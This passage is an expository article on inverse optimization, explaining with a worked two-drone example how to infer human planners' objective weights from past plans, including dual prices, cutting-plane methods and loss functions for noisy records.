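# Inferring Planners' Objective Weights from Their Past Choices by Inverse Optimization

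## What does it mean to infer a planner's weights from past plans?

Inverse optimization is a family of mathematical methods for inferring the aims behind decisions. Ordinary optimization computes the best decision from an objective and a set of constraints. Inverse optimization starts from a decision and looks for an objective (or sometimes constraints) that would make that decision the best one, or close to it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, survey the field and divide its applications into two groups. In design problems, an authority already knows how people decide and sets prices or incentives to lead them to the choices it wants. In estimation problems, the analyst has a record of decisions and wants to infer the preferences that produced them, such as a driver's route preferences from daily trips or a clinician's treatment goals from past plans.

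Inferring a planner's weights means estimating them from plans the planner has already made. The planner here is a person who assigns drones, ground robots or boats to tasks. Software can search through the possible assignments far faster than a person can, but someone must first supply the weights, which are numbers that set how much each aim counts against the others, such as time against risk or fuel against area searched. Planners seldom have these numbers to hand, so the hope is that their past plans contain enough information to estimate them.

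### The forward problem

The ordinary planning problem is to find the best plan given the weights and the constraints. Researchers call this the *forward problem*. It involves a set of vehicles, a set of tasks, and constraints that rule out some plans. For example, a drone cannot search two places at once, it must land before its battery runs out, and the drones must visit every site on the list. Many plans usually satisfy these constraints, so the software ranks them by a score.

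The score is commonly a weighted sum. A *feature* is a measured property of a plan, such as total flight time or expected risk of loss, and a *weight* is the number that fixes how much a feature counts in the score. For a plan x with features f₁(x) to fₖ(x),

score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x).

Solving the forward problem means finding the permissible plan with the lowest score if the features measure costs, or the highest if they measure benefits.

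Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization*, set up such a problem for robot teams that collect data in the field. The software picks one short path segment for each robot from a set of candidates, and the score is a weighted sum of several measures of the information gathered. The weights describe how the people in charge trade one objective off against another. They are kept separate from the numbers that describe the environment, which come from the robots' mapping and localization software, and the inverse step changes only the weights.

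A constraint differs from a feature with a very large weight because no gain elsewhere can make up for violating it. The same quantity can be both constrained and weighted. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models production planning at a Dow Chemical Company plant. The problem is structured like the drone example, with eight products competing for one production unit and working planners' own records to learn from. In the model, hard limits bound the length of a production cycle. The planners prefer a narrower range within those limits, and a cycle within the limits but outside that range is allowed, with a worse score.

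The number of possible plans in a forward problem grows quickly with its size. Ten vehicles and ten tasks, with one task each, allow 3,628,800 assignments, though fast exact algorithms exist for this simple case. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* that finding the best allocation and sequence is NP-hard once the tasks also have deadlines and compulsory waits, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. This difficulty carries over to inference, because an algorithm that tests candidate weights may have to solve the forward problem for each candidate and each past plan.

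A weight can be interpreted only with the unit of its feature. Three points per minute and 180 points per hour express the same preference, and Dixit and colleagues had to rescale their features to similar magnitudes before they could compare the weights. The overall scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. The ranking depends on the ratios between the weights. Each ratio is an *exchange rate*, such as how many minutes of delay a planner accepts to avoid one point of risk.

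### Two drones and two sites

Imagine two drones, A and B, that must search a northern and a southern site. Each drone takes one site, so every mission allows exactly two plans: A goes north and B south, or A goes south and B north. The two features are the minutes that the mission takes and its risk points, a staff estimate of the danger to the drones. The score is

score = minutes + r × risk points,

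and lower is better. Minutes have a weight of 1, which loses nothing so long as time counts for something, because only the ratio affects the ranking. That leaves r, the exchange rate, in minutes per risk point. A planner with r = 2 would accept up to two extra minutes to avoid one point. Nobody has told the software what r is, and the only evidence is a record of three missions.

| Mission | A north: minutes | A north: risk points | A south: minutes | A south: risk points | The planner sent A |
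|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 4 | south |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 25 | 8 | south |
| 3 | 38 | 6 | 30 | 10 | south |

The planner took the slower, safer plan in Mission 1 and the faster, riskier plan in Missions 2 and 3. Each choice implies an inequality that r must satisfy if the planner was minimizing this score.

### Why infer the weights when one could ask

Before fitting anything, Dixit and colleagues interviewed a planner at Dow and found it fairly easy to list what planners care about. They modelled seven of these concerns. One was the cost of holding stock, and four were about stock falling below or rising above a preferred range at the start or end of a production run. The other two were cycles of unusual length and gaps in which the plant stands idle. The interview did not establish how much planners favour one concern over another when they conflict. The researchers write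 that working this out typically takes many discussions between modeller and planner and a good deal of trial and error.

Some of the costs a planner considers have no price. Wear on equipment makes a plant less reliable later, by an amount that is hard to quantify. Future demand is uncertain, and the planner allows for that even where the model does not. Experts can also typically articulate only part of their reasoning, as Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*. A planner may know from experience that too many product families in one facility cause bottlenecks, but never have stated it as a rule. Gombolay and colleagues, who studied ship defence against missiles and the running of a hospital ward, describe the same difficulty and the laborious hand-coding of expert knowledge that results. A supervisor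 watching a robot team in the field has even less time to explain a preference. Shi and colleagues note that the supervisor may see a better route but not know how to change the optimization problem to produce it.

None of this shows that inferred weights are more accurate than stated ones, and interviews still have at least two uses. Someone has to name the candidate features, because a method that fits weights to a fixed list cannot discover features missing from it. A planner can also review the fitted weights and object to them, and Dixit and colleagues went back to an expert planner for that purpose. It seems better to think of inference as a way to estimate how much each feature matters, which interviews do badly.

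Inverse optimization assumes that the planner's choices come from something close to a weighted sum. Holani and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing for decision rules alongside preferences. For example, a scheduler might bring in a second production unit if and only if the first one's output reaches some threshold. If a planner follows a rule like that, a method that can adjust only weights will express the rule as weights, and the analyst may then mistake the rule for a preference.

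### Demonstrations and corrections

A *demonstration* is a human-made plan that the system treats as evidence of the weights. Each record also needs to show which vehicles were free, which tasks were open and what the constraints were, so that the analyst can reconstruct the alternatives. A planner's choice of 50 minutes and 4 risk points is informative only once the analyst knows that 30 minutes and 10 points was also available. The Dow study had 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods, and its method pairs every plan with inputs such as customer demand and current stock.

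The Dow records have peculiarities that an archive of drone missions might well share. The plans show what planners intended at the time of planning, and only the first few periods of each plan were carried out as written, because the planners revised the schedule regularly. The equivalent for drones would be the tasking order rather than the flight log, which also reflects weather, breakdowns and improvisation. Several people wrote the Dow plans, but Dixit and colleagues pooled them as if one decision-maker had made them all. That assumption is convenient with 70 plans, but it may or may not be true.

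A *correction* is a human's change to a plan that the system proposed. In Shi and colleagues' scheme, a supervisor who disagrees with the proposed paths suggests others, one for each robot, and the software searches for weights close to the old ones under which its own algorithm would have produced the suggested paths. A correction has one clear advantage over a demonstration, because the analyst knows of at least one alternative that the person saw and rejected. With a finished plan, the analyst has to assume that the planner would have noticed any better plan that a solver can find.

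Corrections can also be ambiguous. Shi and colleagues give three possible sources of disagreement between supervisor and robots: an oversight in the original design, new information, and a change in what people want. Suppose a planner pulls drone A off the northern site because of a fresh report of a radar there. The risk points for the north were out of date, but r may have been right. A system that can adjust only its weights would adjust them wrongly in response, and would use the wrong weights in missions where there is no radar.

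### Predicting, imitating and outdoing the planner

Suppose an analyst arrives at a value of r. What would count as evidence that the value is any good depends on its use.

The most modest use of inferred weights is to predict what planners are likely to choose, for example so that a headquarters can prepare crews and fuel. These predictions can be tested by fitting the weights to some of the plans and comparing the predictions with the rest. Dixit and colleagues fitted their models to 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, repeated this for five random splits, and measured how far the predicted stock levels were from the actual ones. Weights can pass such a test without being the planner's own. In the two-drone example, the rule "A goes south" predicts every recorded choice correctly without using any weights.

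When the software imitates the planner, its plans replace the planner's. A wrong plan may then be flown, whereas a wrong prediction only wastes some preparation. The evidence therefore has to show that people who know the work would be content to issue the software's plans, including in situations unlike those on record. Imitation does not require weights either, because engineers can train a model to map situations directly to actions (*behaviour cloning*). However, Holani and colleagues warn that this method tends to overfit and that its decisions may not be consistent with the expert's objectives.

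Gombolay and colleagues also do not infer weights. Their method compares each action an expert took with the actions the expert passed over at that moment, and learns to rank them. After 15 demonstrations of synthetic scheduling problems, it predicted the correct action up to 95% of the time. Their more relevant evidence for imitation comes from a Boston hospital, where nurses and doctors accepted 90% of the system's high-quality recommendations.

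The most ambitious use of the inferred weights is to plan better than the planner, and this is also the easiest to claim by mistake. Once r has a value, a solver can find the plan with the lowest score, which by definition scores at least as well as the planner's. This would be true for any value of r, so it is not evidence that the inferred value is right. Showing a real improvement requires a measure independent of the fitted score, such as mission outcomes, an objective that everyone accepted beforehand, or the planner's own judgment of the two plans when they are unlabelled.

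Gombolay and colleagues had such a measure in missile defence, where the task is to stop as many threats as possible with as few resources as possible. After training on 15 perfect expert schedules, their scheduler beat the average expert in a statistically significant portion of the scenarios. They then used its schedules to give a conventional search for the best schedule a head start. The resulting solutions were substantially better than the human experts', and the search ran up to 9.5 times faster than it did without the head start. "Better" has a clear meaning here because the search needs an objective from the outset. Inverse optimization is for planners who cannot write down their objective, and for them an outside measure is much harder to find.

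### Commander's intent

Military planners work for a commander, so an analyst also has to decide whose aims the weights should represent. *Commander's intent* is the commander's statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes the initial version, which the commander refines later in planning, as a succinct written statement of what the force must accomplish and the conditions it must establish. It should at least state the purpose of the main activities, whether they run concurrently or in sequence, which risks the commander does or does not accept, and how all this relates to higher-level objectives. NATO reserves "end state" for a political-strategic statement of the conditions for an acceptable conclusion.

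American usage is more personal. Marine Corps University's teaching page on planning, *3-48 Refine Cmdr's Int*, describes the intent as the commander's "personal expression of the purpose of the operation and endstate". Its companion page, *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, describes it as the most enduring part of the mission, which guides subordinates when they have no specific orders. The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent*, explains that subordinates need this guidance because they may have to depart from the plan when something unforeseen happens, and should do so in a way that fits their superiors' aims. The Association's article is about the difficulty staff trainers have seen commanders have in writing a good statement of intent.

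A commander's intent does not specify weights. The closest NATO doctrine comes to an exchange rate is one of its tests for a candidate plan, which asks whether the plan's likely achievements justify the forces, resources and casualties it is expected to involve. The doctrine gives no rate and leaves the judgement to the commander and staff. A commander of the two drones might write that both searches must end before dark and that the loss of a drone is acceptable. The first condition works like a constraint, while the second suggests a low r without giving a number. A value inferred from past plans could supply that number, provided that sending A south three times served the commander's purpose and was not merely the planner's habit.

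## How does one finished plan constrain the weights?

In Mission 1 the planner chose 50 minutes and 4 risk points over 30 minutes and 10 points. If the planner was minimizing the score, the chosen plan cannot have had the higher one:

50 + 4r ≤ 30 + 10r.

Subtracting 30 and 4r from both sides leaves 20 ≤ 6r, so r is at least 20/6, or about 3.33 minutes per risk point. The planner spent 20 extra minutes to avoid 6 risk points. Someone who valued a point at 2 minutes would have spent at most 12 minutes to avoid them.

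Exact inverse optimization applies this comparison to every alternative. The *inverse-feasible set* is the set of all weights under which the observed plan is exactly optimal. If x̂ is the observed plan and lower scores are better, weights w₁ to wₖ belong to the set when

w₁f₁(x̂) + … + wₖfₖ(x̂) ≤ w₁f₁(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

for every permissible plan x. The analyst can compute the features of both plans, so only the weights are unknown, and each alternative contributes one linear inequality in them. This holds even if the features themselves are complicated functions of the plan. Mission 1 has one alternative and therefore one inequality, and the set contains every r from 3.33 upwards. The choice puts a floor under r and no ceiling over it, and later choices may or may not supply one.

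Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so the set is a cone with its tip at zero. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (Bodur, Chan and Zhu, 2020) points out that all-zero weights always belong to the set, since every plan then scores zero and ties for best. Analysts therefore add a condition that excludes them. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2019) requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. For the two drones, fixing the weight of a minute at 1 also excludes all-zero weights.

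### Too many alternatives to list

There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to assign 20 drones to 20 sites, one site each. A computer that checked a billion inequalities a second would need about 77 years to check one candidate set of weights against every assignment. According to Chan and colleagues, the earliest work in the field still used the definition directly, and concentrated on network problems and others with whole-number decisions, where the list of inequalities is at least finite.

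Most of the inequalities in the list are redundant. Bodur and colleagues give a small example in which seven plans form the corners of the feasible region. Two of the seven inequalities are enough to define the inverse-feasible set, but nobody knows in advance which two.

### Prices in place of the list

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in an article also called *Inverse Optimization*, avoid the list when the forward problem is a *linear program*. In a linear program, the score and the constraints are linear, and the decisions may take fractional values. One-to-one assignment can be written this way by giving each pairing of a drone with a site a variable that equals 1 if the drone goes there and 0 if it does not. The variables for each drone and for each site must sum to 1. The linear program also permits impossible plans, such as sending half of drone A to each of two sites, but this does no harm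 here because some plan with whole drones always achieves the best score.

Every constraint in a linear program has a *dual variable*, which one can think of as a price. Here each drone has a price and so does each site. Suppose an analyst can find prices that satisfy two conditions:

1. For every possible leg, the price of the drone plus the price of the site is no more than the cost of the leg.
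2. For every leg in the observed plan, the two prices add up to exactly the cost of the leg.

The observed plan must then be optimal. Any complete plan uses each drone and each site once, so it costs at least the sum of all the prices, and the observed plan costs exactly that sum. The second condition is a form of *complementary slackness*, the rule that ties the prices to the plan.

We can try this on Mission 1 by splitting its totals by leg and counting its minutes as the sum of the two drones' flying times. The table uses r = 4 and prices of 0 for each drone, 32 for the southern site and 34 for the northern site.

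| Leg | Minutes | Risk points | Cost at r = 4 | Drone price + site price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A north | 12 | 6 | 36 | 34 |
| B south | 18 | 4 | 34 | 32 |
| A south (chosen) | 28 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| B north (chosen) | 22 | 3 | 34 | 34 |

Each leg costs at least the sum of its two prices, and each of the two chosen legs costs exactly that sum. All the prices add up to 66, so no plan can cost less than 66. The planner's plan costs 66, and the alternative costs 70.

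The theory of linear programming also guarantees the converse: if a plan is optimal, suitable prices exist. An analyst can therefore leave r unknown and ask for which values of r any prices work. Raising both drone prices by some amount and lowering both site prices by the same amount changes nothing, so A's price can stay at 0. Write b for the price of drone B, s for the southern site and n for the northern. The chosen legs require

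s = 28 + r and b + n = 22 + 3r,

and the other two require

n ≤ 12 + 6r and b + s ≤ 18 + 4r.

Substituting s into the last inequality gives b ≤ 3r − 10. Since n = 22 + 3r − b, n must be at least 32. But n can be at most 12 + 6r, so suitable prices exist exactly when 32 ≤ 12 + 6r, which is again r ≥ 20/6. At r = 3, the northern price n would have to be at least 32 and at most 30, so no certificate is possible.

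This method is roundabout for two drones, but for 20 drones and 20 sites it replaces 2.4 quintillion comparisons with 40 prices and 400 leg conditions.

The general version works in the same way. Let the forward problem be to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, where c lists the cost of each decision and b now lists the limits in the constraints. The costs c make the observed plan x̂ optimal if and only if there are prices λ ≥ 0 with

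Aᵀλ = c and (Ax̂ − b)·λ = 0.

In the first equation, the prices account for the costs. The second, complementary slackness, makes a constraint's price zero if x̂ satisfies the constraint with room to spare. For example, if a drone lands with battery left over, extra battery would not have improved the plan, so its price is zero. Because x̂ is known, both equations are linear in the unknown costs and prices. They remain linear if the costs are weighted sums of features, as in 28 + r for A's southern leg, and the weights replace the individual costs as unknowns.

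### Choosing weights within the set

The conditions describe a set of weights, but planning software needs one member of it. The usual rule is to choose the member nearest to a prior estimate. Ahuja and Orlin trace optimization researchers' interest in such problems to work on earthquakes, where the unknown costs were the times that seismic waves take to cross parts of the ground. Geologists already had rough estimates of these times and used the observed arrivals to refine them. A planning staff might similarly have an old value of r in a manual.

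If the manual gives r = 2, the rule moves it to 3.33, the nearest value that explains Mission 1. If the manual gives r = 5, the rule leaves it unchanged because that value already explains the plan. The rule moves the weights only far enough for the observed plan to tie for the best score. At r = 3.33 both plans score 63.3, so software using the inferred value might still propose the plan that the planner rejected.

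With several weights, "nearest" needs a definition. Ahuja and Orlin analyse two: the sum of the absolute changes (the L₁ norm) and the largest single change (the L∞ norm). Absolute values are not linear, so the standard method is to write each change as a rise minus a fall, both at least zero, and minimize the sum of all the rises and falls. For the L∞ norm, one more variable represents the largest change. The inverse of a linear program is then also a linear program, which ordinary commercial solvers can handle. Other definitions of distance, such as straight-line distance, do not give a linear program.

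The inferred weights depend on how the change from the prior weights is measured. Suppose the prior weights are 1 per minute and 2 per risk point. Minimizing the sum of the changes lowers the weight per minute to 0.6 and leaves the risk weight at 2. Minimizing the largest change moves the weights to about 0.69 and 2.31. Both methods give an exchange rate of 3.33 minutes per risk point, because with two weights there is only one boundary the solution can reach.

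Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, criticize the standard rule because it treats equivalent weights as different. Weights of 0.6 and 2 express the same preferences as weights of 6 and 20, but the first pair is 0.4 away from the prior of 1 and 2, while the second is 23 away.

Units cause a related problem once there is a third feature. Suppose we add fuel with a prior weight of 1, and both plans in Mission 1 burn the same amount. If time is measured in minutes, the smallest total change again cuts the weight of time to 0.6, which also lowers its weight relative to fuel. If time is measured in hours, its prior weight is 60, and lowering it enough to explain the plan would take a change of 24. Raising the risk weight from 2 to 3.33 is then a much smaller change, and it leaves the exchange rate between time and fuel as it was. The same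 choice therefore produces different exchange rates depending on whether someone recorded time in minutes or hours. Ahuja and Orlin's formulation lets the analyst penalize changes to some weights more than others, which can correct for units and can also protect the estimates that the staff trust most, but someone has to choose those penalties.

### A cost for every leg, or weights that carry over

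Ahuja and Orlin's results for assignment are even more convenient, but they apply to a slightly different problem, in which each leg has its own cost that can change independently of the others. If all changes count equally in the L₁ norm, the analyst needs to solve only one ordinary assignment problem, which gives the best assignment under the prior costs, along with its prices. Then, for each leg in the observed plan but not in the best one, the analyst lowers the cost until it equals the sum of the leg's two prices.

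Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part II*, work through an example with five pairs, in which the observed assignment shares only one pair with the best assignment. Lowering the costs of the observed assignment's other four pairs by 0, 15, 10 and 5 makes the two assignments equally good.

For Mission 1, with a prior of r = 2, this procedure starts from leg costs of 24 for A north, 26 for B south, 30 for A south and 28 for B north. At these costs, the best plan sends A north and B south for a total of 50, while the planner's choice of A south and B north totals 58. With prices of 0 for both drones, 24 for north and 26 for south, each leg the planner chose costs 4 more than the sum of its prices. Lowering A south to 26 and B north to 24 makes both plans cost 50.

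This is nearly useless for describing the planner's preferences. A's southern leg costs 28 + r, which equals 26 only if r is −2, and that would mean the planner likes risk. The new costs also apply only to these four legs on this day, so the analyst can't use them to infer anything about a mission with different sites. To learn something that applies to other missions, the analyst has to make all the legs share the same few weights. Bodur and colleagues include this restriction of costs to combinations of given objectives in their list of side conditions an inverse problem can have. The problem is still a linear program, but solving a single assignment problem is no longer enough.

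Sharing weights also makes the model easier to refute. If each leg can have its own cost, the model can explain any assignment, because giving every leg the same cost makes all assignments tie. A short list of shared weights may fail to explain a plan, and that failure is evidence that a feature is missing or that the planner did not choose the best plan.

### Routes and bundled tasks

The prices work for one-to-one assignment because allowing fractions of a drone does not improve the best score. Many planning problems lack this property. For example, suppose one drone has 60 minutes of battery and there are three sites, P, Q and R. Searching P takes 40 minutes, and Q and R take 30 each, so the drone can search either P alone or both Q and R. The score to maximize is now the total value of the sites searched. If the planner chooses P, then P must be worth at least as much to the planner as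 Q and R combined.

The linear program instead implies that Q and R are worth nothing. It permits a plan that covers P and two thirds of Q, which beats P alone whenever Q has any value. The planner's choice leaves 20 minutes of battery unused, so battery has a shadow price of zero and can't explain why the drone skipped Q and R. An analyst who trusted this result would have the software ignore both sites in future. Bodur and colleagues warn that dropping the whole-number requirement can lead to arbitrarily bad approximations. Routing has the same difficulty, because a mixture of half-flown routes can score better than any complete route.

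Problems that mix whole-number and continuous decisions do have a kind of dual, but Chan and colleagues explain that it replaces each list of prices with a function, and describing the function can take exponentially many variables and constraints. The main practical alternative goes back to the original list of inequalities and generates them only as needed. Wang proposed this *cutting-plane* method for inverse problems in 2009:

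1. Start with the prior weights and an empty list of inequalities.
2. Solve the forward problem with the current weights.
3. If the resulting plan scores no better than the observed plan, stop, because the current weights are in the inverse-feasible set.
4. Otherwise, add the inequality stating that the observed plan must score at least as well as this one. Find the weights nearest to the prior that satisfy every inequality on the list, and return to step 2.

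Suppose the prior values of P, Q and R are 5, 4 and 3. The solver returns Q and R, which total 7, so the procedure adds the inequality "P is worth at least Q plus R". Raising P to 7 is one of the smallest changes that satisfies it; lowering Q to 2 is equally small. With P at 7, the solver finds nothing worth more than P alone, and the procedure stops. Each inequality cuts off the weights on one side of a flat boundary, hence the name.

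Ahuja and Orlin use the same test in their most general result, which shows that if a forward problem with a linear score can be solved in polynomial time (the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), then so can its inverse under either norm. They check candidate costs by solving the forward problem once, which yields a violated inequality if there is one. Their proof relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, which they describe as not yet practical for large problems.

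Routing and bundled tasks do not meet that condition in general. For such problems, Bulut and Ralphs show that it is *coNP-complete* to decide whether any weights within a given distance of the prior make the observed plan optimal. For questions in this class, a "no" always has a short proof, but a "yes" may not, because confirming that weights work means ruling out every better plan. The corresponding forward question, whether some plan reaches a given score, is NP-complete, and the plan itself is a short proof of a "yes". The two problems are about equally hard in theory. In practice, the computing time for the inverse problem comes from solving the forward problem repeatedly.

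Bodur and colleagues tested Wang's original method on 219 instances built from a standard library of difficult optimization problems, including scheduling, shipment and assignment. The method solved 66 of them within an hour each. In more than a quarter of the instances, it did not produce a single inequality within the hour.

Their improvements use the fact that any permissible alternative plan gives a valid inequality, even if it is not the best plan. The solver can therefore stop once it has found a plan better than the observed one. It can also look first among plans that differ from the observed one in only a few decisions, where the search is faster and the inequalities are often stronger. The best variant solved 136 instances. No version solved the other 83, largely because the final check in step 3 still requires solving the forward problem in full.

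These figures are only a rough guide for drone planners. The instances had 3,185 variables on average, and the researchers allowed each variable its own weight in the objective. A mission model with five shared weights would probably need far fewer inequalities, since the weights can be wrong in fewer directions. But if the staff's software takes an hour to find the best routes for one mission, even a handful of rounds for a single past plan would take most of a working day.

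The procedure can also prove that no weights fit. Suppose a planner had sent the drones on a mission of 52 minutes and 11 risk points when the plan with 30 minutes and 10 points was available. The chosen plan is both slower and riskier, so no positive value of r makes it optimal. The planner may have made a mistake, or may have cared about something that neither feature measures. Exact inverse optimization finds no fitting weights in either case, and would find none even if the plan had been only one minute slower at equal risk. Fitting weights to real records therefore requires some measure of how far a plan is from optimal.

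## How are weights fitted to many imperfect plans?

Mission 1 requires r to be at least 3.33 minutes per risk point, Mission 2 at most 5, and Mission 3 at most 2. No value of r satisfies both the first and third conditions, so exact inverse optimization has no solution. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) points out that noise in the recorded decisions can cause this even when the planner's preferences are stable. Whatever the cause, the analyst has to look for the weights that fit the plans best rather than weights that make every plan optimal.

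"Best" needs a definition. A *loss function* ℓ gives each past plan a number that measures how badly candidate weights w explain it, and the number is zero if the plan is optimal under w. With N past plans, Chan and colleagues write the general fitting problem as minimizing

κh(w) + (1/N) × (ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)).

The term h(w) expresses a preference among weights, such as closeness to a value in the staff manual, and κ sets how much that preference counts relative to the fit to the records. The three missions show why the choice of ℓ matters more than it may seem to.

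### Measuring the misfit in minutes

The *suboptimality loss* is how much worse the observed plan scores than the best plan under the candidate weights. If w·f(x) stands for the weighted sum of features of plan x, and x̂ is the observed plan, then

ℓ(w) = w·f(x̂) − min w·f(x),

where the minimum runs over all permissible plans. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*. It rewards weights under which the planner's choices were cheap mistakes, if they were mistakes at all.

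For the two drones, the losses on Missions 1, 2 and 3 are 20 − 6r, 3r − 15 and 4r − 8 minutes, or zero where these expressions are negative. The table shows these losses at several exchange rates. Its last column gives the number of missions in which the planner's plan is not among the best.

| r | Mission 1 loss | Mission 2 loss | Mission 3 loss | Total | Plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
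| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 2 |

The total loss is smallest at r = 10/3, where it is 5.33 minutes. Between r = 2 and r = 10/3, raising r by one reduces the loss for Mission 1 by 6 minutes and increases the loss for Mission 3 by 4, so the total falls until the loss for Mission 1 reaches zero. In effect, the fit attributes the error to Mission 3 because its plans differed by fewer risk points.

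The estimate of r depends on how the analyst combines the losses. Minimizing the sum of squared losses gives an r of about 2.92. Minimizing the largest loss gives 2.8, where Missions 1 and 3 each have a loss of 3.2 minutes. A compromise between conflicting choices may match neither of them. Here, for example, both compromise values predict the wrong plan in two of the three missions, while 3.33 does so in only one.

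When the forward problem is a linear program, minimizing total suboptimality is another linear program that includes the prices from the exact method. At r = 3, no prices could certify the planner's plan for Mission 1 as optimal, because any prices that satisfy the leg-cost constraints sum to at most 60 and the plan costs 62. The loss is the difference, 2. For routing and bundled tasks, an algorithm can calculate the loss by solving the forward problem once per past plan.

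In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) note that records sometimes contain plans the model forbids. For example, a delivery driver may visit a customer twice when the model allows only one visit. Such a plan can score better than every plan the model allows, which makes its loss negative and lets it offset real misfits in other plans. They therefore count negative losses as zero.

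### Measuring the distance between plans

An analyst who wants to predict plans may prefer to compare the plans themselves. The *predictability loss*, or distance loss, is

ℓ(w) = min ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where x now runs only over the plans that are optimal under w. It rewards weights whose best plan looks like the planner's, and it ignores how much the difference matters.

If we write each plan of the two-drone problem as four zeros and ones, one for each possible leg, the two plans differ in all four places. The squared distance is therefore 4 for a miss and 0 for a match, so minimizing its total means minimizing the number of misses. This doesn't settle whether r is at most 2 or between 3.33 and 5, since values in either range miss one mission. With 20 drones, the squared distance can also separate small errors from large ones. It is 4 when two drones are swapped and 40 when all 20 are reassigned.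 But swapping two identical drones at the same base also gives 4, the same as a swap that sends a fragile drone past a radar.

Distance is also much harder to minimize. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that the fitting problem is NP-hard even when the forward problem is an easy convex one. The distance loss is flat except for jumps where the weights cross a boundary, so a search algorithm has no slope to follow. The suboptimality loss slopes down toward better weights. It is also convex when the objective is a weighted sum of features, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

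Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that the easy loss can stand in for the hard one if the score is *strongly convex* in the decisions, which means that the score rises at least quadratically as a plan moves away from the best one. For a convex, differentiable score, suboptimality is at least γ/2 times the squared distance between the predicted and real plans, where γ measures this curvature. A small loss therefore means the two plans are close. A weighted sum that is linear in the assignments has γ = 0, so the inequality no longer limits the distance. In Mission 1, for example, the plans tie at r = 3.33, and the suboptimality loss is zero whichever plan the software proposes.

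### All-zero weights and what replaces them

As in the exact method, the analyst has to exclude all-zero weights. They give a total suboptimality loss of zero, which no other weights can match on the three missions. Excluding only exact zero is not enough, because halving every weight still halves the loss. A normalization prevents this by fixing the scale of the weights, as the weight of 1 per minute does in the drone example. Another common normalization sets the length of the weight vector to 1.

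The choice of normalization is harmless when some set of weights explains every plan, because rescaling the weights never changes which plan is best. When the plans contradict each other, it can change which weights fit best. Suppose Mission 3 had occurred twice, with the same choice both times. If the analyst fixes the weight of a minute at 1, the total loss is 8 at r = 2 and 10.67 at r = 3.33, so the best fit is r = 2. If the analyst instead fixes the weight of a risk point at 1, the losses, now measured in risk points, are 4 at r = 2 and 3.2 at r = 3.33, so the best fit is r = 3.33, even though the planner's choices are the same. Chan and colleagues also describe a relative version of the loss, which divides the observed plan's score by the best score and subtracts 1. It doesn't change when all weights are scaled together, but it biases the fit by making a five-minute misfit count for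 less on a long mission than on a short one.

### A margin around the planner's choice

Without Mission 3, any r from 3.33 to 5 would explain the record, but the end points would be poor choices because each makes one mission a tie. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recommend the *incenter*, the weight vector whose angle to the nearest boundary of the consistent set is as large as possible. With two weights, it bisects the angle between the boundaries, which here gives r = 4.01.

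An equivalent calculation avoids angles. Find the shortest weight vector w for which

w·f(x̂) + ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ w·f(x)

holds for every alternative x in every mission. The planner's plan must now win by a margin, and the margin grows with the difference between the two plans' features. All-zero weights fail this test, so no separate normalization is needed. The calculation is a convex problem, provided that the consistent set has an interior. The units still matter somewhat: measuring time in hours moves the incenter from 4.01 to about 4.17 minutes per point.

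The *circumcenter* is another definition of the middle. It minimizes the largest angle to any consistent weight vector, which limits the error if the true weights lie in a far corner of the set. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that even evaluating a candidate circumcenter can be NP-hard. The incenter instead protects against small errors in the data, which shift the set's boundaries. With only two weights, the two definitions coincide.

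For contradictory records, the same researchers relax the margin into the *augmented suboptimality loss*,

ℓ(w) = max [w·f(x̂) − w·f(x) + d(x̂, x)],

where the maximum runs over all permissible plans and d measures how different x is from the observed plan. Setting d to zero gives back the ordinary suboptimality loss. With d above zero, the loss also penalizes weights under which the planner's choice only just wins. If we keep the minute's weight at 1 and ask for a margin of one minute, the best fit to all three missions is r = 3.5. Missions 1 and 2 then have clear winners, both matching the planner.

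The margin also gives all-zero weights a positive loss, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Let d be 1 whenever two plans differ, and let both weights be any nonnegative number. All-zero weights then have a total loss of 3. The best weights, 1/15 per minute and 0 per risk point, reduce it only to 2.8. Such a small improvement suggests that the three missions contradict each other too much to support fitting both weights at once.

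When there are many drones, solving every past mission exactly at every step is impractical. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues designed an algorithm that updates the weights from a random sample of missions and accepts approximate solutions of the forward problem.

### Does more data cure noise?

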